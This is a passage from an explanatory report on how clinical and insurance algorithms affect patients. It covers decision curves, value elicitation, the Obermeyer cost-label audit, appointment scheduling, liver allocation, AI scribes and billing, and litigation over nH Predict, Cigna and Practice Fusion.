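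Developers can at least test a model without committing to one ratio by using decision curve analysis, which scores the model at a range of thresholds. The score is the number of true cases found minus a deduction for false alarms, and the deduction depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true case. If a model at that threshold finds 40 cancers among 1,000 women and causes 180 false alarms, it scores 40 − 180 ÷ 9, or 20. That is as good as finding 20 cancers with no false alarms. If 50 of the women have cancer, recalling everyone would score 50 − 950 ÷ 9, or about −56, so at this threshold the model is well worth using. But a doctor can't tell from the curve which threshold the next patient would choose.

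### Putting a number on what a patient wants

All of this requires a value for *u*. The simplest way to get one is a rating scale, on which the patient scores a state of health between death and perfect health. Rating scales are easy to understand, but they don't measure what she would give up or risk to avoid that state, which is what the decision is about.

The time trade-off measures how much time she would give up to avoid the side effects. The interviewer asks her to choose between ten years with the side effects of treatment A and a shorter time in good health, and varies the shorter time until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at four years, *u* is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4.

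In the standard gamble, the patient chooses between ten years with the side effects for certain and a gamble that gives her ten years of normal health with probability *p* and death with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until she has no preference, and *u* is the value of *p* at that point. The same woman might refuse the gamble if her chance of health were below 70%, so her *u* would be 0.7.

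With 0.4, treatment A is worth 1.2 quality-adjusted years and B is better. With 0.7, A is worth 2.1 and is clearly better. Neither answer need be a mistake, because the gamble also reflects her fear of dying now, and the time trade-off also reflects how much she cares about distant years. Wording matters too. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90% of people survive it, but hesitate when told that it kills 10%. Yu and colleagues list sensitivity to framing and context among the weaknesses of these methods, along with bias and the difficulty of using them on a large scale. They also note that the methods miss much of what people go through when they face a real decision.

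The numbers are still useful, because their range shows whether the choice is close, which a ranked list doesn't. If every method puts a patient's *u* between 0.6 and 0.9, A is better throughout and the disagreement doesn't matter. If the methods range from 0.4 to 0.7, the choice is close, and she and her doctor need to talk about it for longer.

### When the questions shape the answer

A patient may also not have a fixed preference yet. People facing a serious illness for the first time often don't know how they would trade months of life against comfort, and work it out by deciding. Allen and colleagues call this process of forming one's values by choosing "formative autonomy". They worry that a language model meant to help patients clarify their values might interfere with it. The wording and order of the model's questions could imply a particular trade-off between longevity and quality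 of life, or settle a question the patient had good reason to leave open.

Even a small effect could change the choice. A woman who is inclined to put *u* at about 0.4 would choose B. If a model first asks what she still hopes to see her grandchildren do, she may end the conversation nearer 0.5, which would make A the better choice. Asking first what she fears about hospital might move her the other way. A hospital that earned more from A would have a reason to prefer the first opening question, and Allen and colleagues warn that commercial interests could influence how developers design these systems.

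Even so, they favour using language models to support consent, with a doctor discussing the patient's goals before the patient talks to the model and reviewing a record of the conversation afterwards. Patients often keep questions to themselves for fear of wasting the doctor's time, and may ask a machine more freely. Doctors can't avoid framing the options either, and gifts from industry influence them too. Allen and colleagues also think a model's influence is easier to audit than a doctor's. That seems right for its output, since an auditor can run the same case a thousand times with small changes. It is less clear that the reasons behind the output are easier to audit, because nobody can yet trace exactly how most of these models get from a question to an answer.

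Letting patients choose how a model talks to them would not remove its influence. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, had GPT-4 write conversations in four styles between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. In the paternalistic style, the doctor recommended removing the breast. In the deliberative style, where the doctor reasons with the patient about which values are worth pursuing, the two settled on removing only the tumour, followed by radiation. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so the study shows only that a model can imitate the styles. But the case was the same each time, and a patient who picks a style may be picking part of her treatment without knowing it.

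### Checking whether treatment matches values

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) try to make the dispute between McDougall and Di Nucci testable. They distinguish two ways Watson might affect a patient's autonomy. The way it presents results might affect decisional autonomy, roughly the ability to reach a decision that reflects one's own values. For instance, a patient might take "for consideration" to mean medically second-rate. The way it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy, the ability to act on a decision. For example, the treatment she would want might never appear on the list because the specialists who trained the program seldom used it.

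To estimate the effect, they borrow a measure called value-congruence from research on patient decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that explain the options. Value-congruence is the degree to which patients' choices match what they say matters to them. Using it improves on arguing about whether Watson is a threat, because a hospital could measure congruence with and without the program.

A high score could still mislead. If 80 of 100 patients have a *u* above 0.45 and all 100 follow a survival ranking, 80% will get the treatment that matches their values, although nobody asked what those values were. The other 20 are the ones to look at, because they all get a treatment that doesn't match their values.

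Deciding when to record patients' values is harder. If researchers record them after the conversation, a program that persuades everyone to prize survival and then recommends A will score 100%. If they record them beforehand, a patient who thought hard and changed her mind will count as a failure. Allen and colleagues see a similar problem with comparing the choices of patients who used a language model with those of patients who did not, since a model that helped people understand their options would change their choices too. They suggest also checking whether patients stand by the decision later and can explain it in terms of their own priorities.

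Few studies so far could settle the matter. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a review of 39 publications on using AI to plan care with patients, which were too different to combine into an estimate of any effect. A useful experiment would give all patients the same facts and randomize only the order in which a model asks about their values. Because every group would have the same information, better understanding could not explain a difference between their choices.

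## Audits of algorithms in use

In an audit, researchers compare the output of a working system with separate information about the same people. The best-known audit in medicine is Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the commercial score described earlier, which hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study, published in 2019, used data on patients from 2013 to 2015, so it is evidence of the effects of using cost as the label at that time, and products on sale today may behave differently.

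### A cost label at work

The audit covered a care-management programme at a large academic hospital. Software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment. It asked primary care doctors to consider whether the programme would help their patients in the rest of the top 45%.

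Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients. They could see the score, its input data, the label and the patients' medical records, a combination outside researchers rarely get. To measure health, they counted each patient's active chronic illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict and also looked at blood tests and blood pressure.

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score. But the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an audit that checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White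 patients.

The explanation fits the need-times-access model. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis.

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm would probably raise it less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm can only predict.

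### Changing the label

The researchers then used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table gives the share of each outcome that fell to the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and the proportion of those patients who were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
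| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Total cost was a poor label even for a hospital that cared only about money. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on total cost was worse at finding patients with avoidable costs than the model trained to predict those costs. The model trained on illness found about 40% more chronic illness than the total-cost model and nearly as much avoidable cost. In this case, the hospital could have served sicker patients with little or no financial loss.

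Doctors had the final say on enrolment for many patients but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

### What happened after 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a new label combining predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past data, and neither the paper nor the company's public response gives results from a corrected version in use.

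The paper did not name the product. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the Optum division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the researchers objected to hospitals using predicted cost to decide who needed care. The company also said that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care for health systems and doctors to address.

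Later work has supported the main finding. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, criticise several popular tests of fairness but agree that cost is a poor proxy for need. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, note that most attempts to reduce bias adjust the model or its threshold, and few address the data used to build the model.

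Some health systems now avoid models that predict cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit at the University of California, Davis, of a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital or visit an emergency department in the next year. The auditors compared predicted with actual unplanned visits by race, gender and neighbourhood. This check is useful, but like the one the cost score passed in 2019, it tests the model against the outcome it was built to predict. Emergency visits, like cost, are an imperfect measure of need, since people who can't get an ordinary appointment may make more of them.

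### Missed appointments and early discharge

In the next two cases the predictions may have been accurate, and the trouble came from what the institution did with them.

A patient who misses an appointment leaves a doctor idle, so many clinics book two patients into some slots. If two patients who each have a 40% chance of missing the appointment share a slot, both will come, and one will have to wait, only 36% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, this will happen 81% of the time. Double-booking the patients most likely to miss appointments therefore keeps the total wait down. But a patient from the 40% pair who does come on time has a 60% chance of finding that the other has come too.

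*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines appointment scheduling using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. Standard scheduling methods minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. This sum is the same whether the waiting is shared out or falls mostly on one group. With the clinic's data, these methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

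The researchers then changed the objective to minimise the wait of whichever racial group would wait longest. This removed the gap at a similar cost to the clinic. Methods that ignored race could not both remove the gap and keep the cost similar. Obermeyer and colleagues had reduced the bias in the care-management score without using race, because that bias came from the label the algorithm was trained to predict.

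Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* describes the second case, a near miss at the University of Chicago's hospital. In late 2017, data scientists there began building a model to predict how long patients would stay. Managers planned to use it to find the patients most likely to leave early and give them a case manager, who would remove anything that might delay their discharge. The plan was meant to save the hospital money and let patients go home sooner.

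Adding patients' postcodes made the model more accurate, as Marshall Chin, a doctor at the hospital, explains in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. People from poor or mostly African-American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have sent case managers to a whiter and richer group of patients, who probably needed them less. The data scientists noticed the problem before this happened and began working with the hospital's equity committee. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin wrote with Google researchers, also describes the case.

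A hospital could use a similar model to help patients whose discharge is likely to be delayed. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) set out to predict which patients will remain in hospital after they no longer need acute care. Using predictions this way still serves the hospital's interest in freeing beds, but it directs attention to patients who need help.

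Chin suggests another remedy, adjusting the thresholds so that groups receive equal help. Coots and colleagues argue that equal rates can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Their example is lung-cancer screening, where a scan is worthwhile for a typical person whose risk is above 2%. In their data, 74% of Black people and 62% of White people were above that level. To screen both groups at the White rate, a clinic would have to raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, and some who would benefit from a scan would not get one. The same could happen in Chicago if patients from poorer neighbourhoods needed case managers more often than others. Unequal rates are therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the auditor knows how need differs between the groups.

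### A score that maximises survival

The British score for allocating donated livers has no financial objective, yet it has also led to a dispute about whose interests come first. Until 2018, the health service offered livers to transplant centres by region. For most adults who need a liver but are not in immediate danger, it now offers livers from donors who have suffered brain death to a named patient, chosen with a Transplant Benefit Score. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. In outline,

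benefit = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe separate statistical models for the two terms.

This formula tends to favour older patients. Among patients assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit, it predicts a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, the predictions are nearly the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The predicted gain is therefore almost twice as large for the older patients, although the two groups' liver disease is equally severe on the standard British measure. Some younger patients have to become much sicker before they are likely to be offered a liver.

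The predicted survival times are so close partly because the score counts only the first five years. A 30-year-old might live for decades with a new liver, but the years after the fifth add nothing to the score. One reason for a limit is that predictions decades ahead would be very uncertain. Still, the choice of five years affects who receives a liver, and it is a judgment about fairness as well as statistics.

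NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) found that the age mix of people receiving livers had changed, although the age mix of people joining the list for a non-urgent transplant had not changed significantly. Since the scheme began, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival a year after a transplant did not change significantly. The organisation updated the score's estimates in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. It also disclosed that an untested change in September 2019 had, for eight days, altered which patients appeared as candidates.

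### AI note-taking and billing

Unlike payers, hospitals and doctors paid for each service benefit financially when the record shows a sicker patient or a more complicated visit. AI scribes now record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note, and related tools suggest billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

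Advisory Board (2026) describes three ways a scribe can raise income. A fuller note may justify a higher-paid visit code, the software may suggest codes the doctor would have left out, and the time saved may let the doctor see more patients, with no change in how visits are coded.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe increased their output by 1.81 relative value units a week, or 5.8%. Medicare uses these units to price doctors' work. According to Becker's, in *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, these doctors also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and the extra units were worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates.

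The extra visits may explain much of the increase. Assuming an average visit is worth 1.5 units, 0.8 more visits account for 1.2 of the 1.81 units. The remaining 0.6 could come from more services at each visit, better records of the same services, or exaggeration. The researchers could not separate extra services from more accurate notes and coding. They found no rise in refused claims, but this is only weak evidence against exaggeration because a payer can pay an inflated claim without noticing. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, told Medical Economics (*Cost is the wrong way to judge medical AI, physicians argue*, 2026) that scribes probably pay for themselves through time saved and more patients seen.

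An analysis by the data company Trilliant Health, summarised by HLTH (2026), found larger changes. At six health systems that had adopted scribes, the share of new patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, and the share for established patients rose by 7 to 12 points. AI can't explain the whole rise, because the period began years before most doctors had scribes and the US rules for choosing these billing codes changed in 2021. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief discusses the possibility that better records, rather than deliberate overbilling, explain the increase.

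Insurers have reported a similar trend in hospitals. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* summarises a Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis of claims from about 62 million members. Inpatient costs per member rose 9% between 2023 and 2024, and the insurers attributed about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding, most of it at a tenth of hospitals. Insurers pay these bills, so they have a financial interest in the finding. Claims also do not normally record whether AI wrote the underlying note.

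People in the industry seem to have less doubt about the trend than researchers express in published studies. Advisory Board quotes Caroline Pearson, executive director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers privately agree it is "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity".

Higher billing codes with AI scribes could mean that doctors used to leave out work they had done. For example, a patient who comes about her knee may mention that she sometimes feels dizzy. If the doctor examines her for dizziness and adjusts her blood-pressure tablets, the scribe records work that the doctor might have left out. If the doctor only nods but the scribe lists dizziness as a problem managed at the visit, the bill is too high. Independent coders could distinguish these cases by comparing recordings with notes and bills. However, GAO warns that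 some tools do not keep the recordings and that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy.

TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports another possible lead: more maternity patients are being coded as having anaemia from blood loss. If more women were really losing that much blood, hospitals should also have treated more of them for it. Checking this would not require recordings, though it would miss mild cases that need no treatment. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health have begun a nationwide study of AI scribes and spending.

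So far, there is fairly good evidence that billing rises after hospitals adopt AI scribes, but only weak evidence about why. The cause matters to patients as well as payers, because an overstated diagnosis can raise a patient's share of the bill and mislead the next doctor who reads the record.

### Intent and individual harm

An audit with good data can show who ranks above whom and whether the people ranked lower were sicker, but not why the owner chose the goal. The 2019 results would have looked the same whether Optum had never considered the difference between cost and need, or had known about it and kept the cost label because its customers wanted to save money. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that this was "not a story of good and evil". Emails, contracts and sales material would be better evidence of intent, but outside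 researchers seldom see them. Courts can order companies to produce such documents, as in the litigation over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital.

A ranking also cannot show that a particular patient was harmed. Suppose a Black woman with five chronic illnesses scored just below the cut-off in 2014 and had a stroke the next year. The audit makes it likely that a fairer score would have put her forward for the programme, but her doctor might still not have enrolled her, she might have declined, or the nurses might not have prevented the stroke. To estimate how much patients lost as a group, researchers would need to know how much the programme helps people like her, ideally from a trial that assigned places at random. That estimate would be an average, so it would not show whether the programme would have prevented her stroke.

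## Court cases and investigations

Lawsuits and government investigations can reveal a company's reasons for using a system, but some of the claims made in them are unproven. A complaint contains untested allegations. The company may admit some of them in its formal answer or in a settlement. A judge, jury or investigator makes a finding only after weighing evidence. The lawsuit over nH Predict, the best-known case about AI and insurance, has so far produced many allegations, a few admissions and no finding on how the insurer used the tool.

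### What nH Predict does

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older patient often moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and rehabilitation. A Medicare Advantage plan pays for as long as the patient needs that level of care. NaviHealth, which manages this care for insurers, built nH Predict to forecast what each patient would need. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's services in July 2019 and bought the company in 2020 for $2.5 billion.

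In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients and families suing UnitedHealth describe a tool that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, their risk of returning to hospital, where they will probably go next, and how many days they will stay.

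The dispute is mainly about the estimated number of days, which would be too low if insurers had ended past patients' stays early. Nobody outside the company can currently check whether insurers did this.

### The allegations and UnitedHealth's answer

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who is now a critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's records show the fractures, that he received physical therapy in July 2022, that he or others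 appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It says it does not know enough to confirm much of the rest.

The families allege that UnitedHealth let the forecast replace the judgement of doctors. They say the company told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined those who didn't, that denials usually began within 14 days, and that staff refused to show patients the tool's reports because they were proprietary. They also say that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial. UnitedHealth denies all of this. (The 1% target presumably applied to an average over many patients, since 1% of a 17-day stay is only about four hours.)

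UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that nH Predict is a guide for planning care. A spokesman quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) said that it helps the company tell families and providers what assistance a patient may need, and that the company does not use it to decide coverage. In its 2026 memorandum, the company says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They can approve care, but only naviHealth's 122 or so medical directors, all of them physicians, can deny it. The company says these directors apply Medicare's rules to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

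However, according to the same memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though they make the final choice of date. The forecast could therefore affect when coverage ends, even if a doctor makes every decision. For example, if the tool predicts a stay of 16 days, the coordinator might schedule a review for day 15. A doctor might then read the file, decide that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care, and end the coverage. Without the forecast, the first review might have been on day 25.

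An early review may suit patients who are glad to go home, but it would be harmful if doctors ended stays near the predicted date whether or not patients had recovered. Researchers could check whether this happens by comparing patients in similar condition who had different predicted dates, but they would need the company's records.

### What the court has decided so far

Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the families' seven claims in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because federal Medicare law governs how these insurers decide on coverage and overrides state law on the subject. The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Both rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents, which told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their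 care, whereas the families say software made those decisions.

The outcome will therefore depend on whether doctors or the software made the decisions, not on whether the decisions were medically right. UnitedHealth could win if doctors made them, even if many denials were mistaken, and the families could win if the software did, even if many of the patients had been ready to leave. One of the dismissed claims, insurance bad faith, would have required the court to judge whether the denials and the use of nH Predict were reasonable.

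Tunheim also excused the families from finishing Medicare's four-level appeals process, which is normally required before a lawsuit. They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials after successful appeals and paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process, so that hardly anyone could reach a court. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling was a victory for the families but not a finding that UnitedHealth had done these things.

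The next important ruling concerned documents. UnitedHealth objected to handing over much of what the families wanted, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins settled the dispute on 9 March 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). She required the company to disclose:

- how nH Predict works, who developed it, what they hoped to gain from it, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions
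- documents on the purchase of naviHealth that concern post-acute claims or the savings expected on them
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims, and the work of its internal AI review board

Some of these documents go back to 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool, so that the families can compare its practices before and after. Elkins did not make the company hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, which she considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The families may therefore learn what managers wanted from nH Predict but be unable to audit it the way Obermeyer and colleagues audited the care-management score. Elkins left open whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to decide coverage.

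UnitedHealth said it could not collect nine years of records in three weeks, and the judge extended its deadline to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

The families also want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth has denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and estimated that the case would be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September she moved the deadline for their expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose extensions to other dates (court's *Minute Entry*, 2026), so the later dates are likely to be postponed too.

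At the same hearing she allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the families propose to measure their losses by the price of their plans. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans that promised human review. Damages calculated this way would not depend on how many members lost care they needed.

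Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar lawsuit. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of the case in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* and let the rest continue.

### Why 90% is not the error rate

In September 2026, nearly three years after families sued UnitedHealth, posts were again circulating that claimed the company denies care with an AI that is wrong 90% of the time. The number comes from the complaint, in which the families allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but have not yet shown it. Even if the number is accurate, it covers only the denials that someone appealed.

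The families also say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, 180 of them successful. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, and the 90% gives no direct information about them. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because it comes from a KFF study of Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves and are separate from Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group says the 90% appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not its own plans.

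There are better figures for Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that its insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Successful appeals therefore overturned roughly 10% of all denials. Based on the appeals data alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if none was.

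People who appeal are not typical of those who are denied. Those with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. But a confused or exhausted patient with nobody to help may accept a denial that is obviously wrong. A successful appeal also does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent in missing records afterwards.

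A random sample of denials avoids most of these problems. Government inspectors had experts review 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association, reports that 13% of the prior authorization denials and 18% of the payment denials were wrong. If the 13% rate still applied in 2023, insurers wrongly refused more than 400,000 requests that year. This is a serious problem, but both rates are far below a 90% error rate. The sample covered all kinds of care, so it doesn't show how often denials were wrong when UnitedHealth used nH Predict.

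Appeals are more informative about incentives. In the earlier formula for what an insurer earns from a denial, *r* was the chance that someone appeals and wins. With 12% of denials appealed and 80% of appeals won, *r* is about 0.1, so the insurer keeps the saving from roughly nine denials in ten.

### The Senate investigation

*Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024), published in October 2024 by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, draws on documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It concludes that the insurers were "intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits" (quoted in AHA, 2024). The AHA represents hospitals, which lose income when insurers refuse these stays.

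The staff found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied post-acute requests at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana denied them at more than 16 times its overall rate. These ratios also depend on how often each insurer denied other requests, so they don't show that Humana was the strictest of the three.

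Axios (2024) notes that UnitedHealthcare's denials rose while it was automating its reviews. Elkins cited the increase when she ordered the company to produce older documents. But the figures are weak evidence about nH Predict. They cover requests made before a stay begins, whereas much of the lawsuit concerns decisions to end a stay. They also include rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool. 2020 is a poor baseline because insurers suspended some of their usual checks early in the pandemic. UnitedHealthcare said that the report mischaracterised its practices and left out Medicare's own demand for closer scrutiny of this kind of care.

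According to its internal documents, CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient stays had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It later started a project that used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. Staff first expected the project to save about $4 million a year, but within months they had raised the estimate to $77.3 million over three years. The documents show that managers measured the tool by the money it saved, but they don't show how much of the saving came from cutting care that patients needed.

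A UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. In effect, such a model would estimate *r* for each patient. A company could use it to catch bad denials before sending them out, or to refuse care to the people least likely to appeal. The staff did not show that UnitedHealthcare did either.

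### Cigna's batch denials

The argument over nH Predict is about whether doctors or software made the decisions. At Cigna, a doctor signed every denial, but reporters questioned whether the doctors had read the files.

Cigna's PxDx system compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers it justified. If the codes don't match, the system sends the claim to a company doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors approved the denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

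ProPublica also obtained a 2014 internal presentation about adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Cigna's staff estimated that refusing to pay for the test would save about $2.4 million a year and that only 5% of patients would appeal. They noted that patients might have to pay more themselves.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it covers only some low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. The review does not prevent the treatment being reviewed, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the reviews broke the terms of their plans. According to the court's *Minute Order* (2026), the patients had until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent a larger group, and Cigna has until 23 December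 to respond.

If the reporting is accurate, a law requiring a human to review each denial would have changed little at Cigna unless it also specified what the reviewer had to read.

### Home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas case got further, and it involved a public programme with no shareholders. Arkansas pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire. Everyone in a group received the same number of hours. The groups were based on research into how much care similar people had used, so the algorithm relied on past use as a proxy for need.

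Some people got more hours of care and others lost many. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. State officials said the algorithm was more consistent than nurses, who might treat two similar people differently. Consistency is a reasonable aim, but a consistent method can still give everyone in a group too little care.

Legal aid lawyers sued, and their questions revealed two errors. The software had left out diabetes for a time, and it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly reduced people's hours. Patients had been unable to find these errors themselves because the nurses could tell them only that the computer had set their hours.

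In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. The following year a trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced it, because the state had not given the public proper notice. The judge did not decide how many hours anyone needed, or find that the state had adopted the algorithm to save money.

### Practice Fusion's opioid alert

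Practice Fusion is the clearest case of a company selling influence over clinical software, because it admitted doing so. It supplied doctors' offices with electronic records that included alerts suggesting what to do for a particular patient. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker's marketing department for an alert about pain. It had told the drug company that the alert would pay for itself by leading doctors to prescribe more opioids. The alert, which ran from 2016 to 2019, prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then listed treatments that included extended-release opioids, the kind the drug company sold. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges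 that included paying Practice Fusion.

The civil settlement also covered alerts that other drug companies had paid for. Prosecutors alleged that the companies had helped choose the guidelines behind some alerts, the patients who would trigger them, and the wording. Practice Fusion's criminal admissions covered only the opioid deal.

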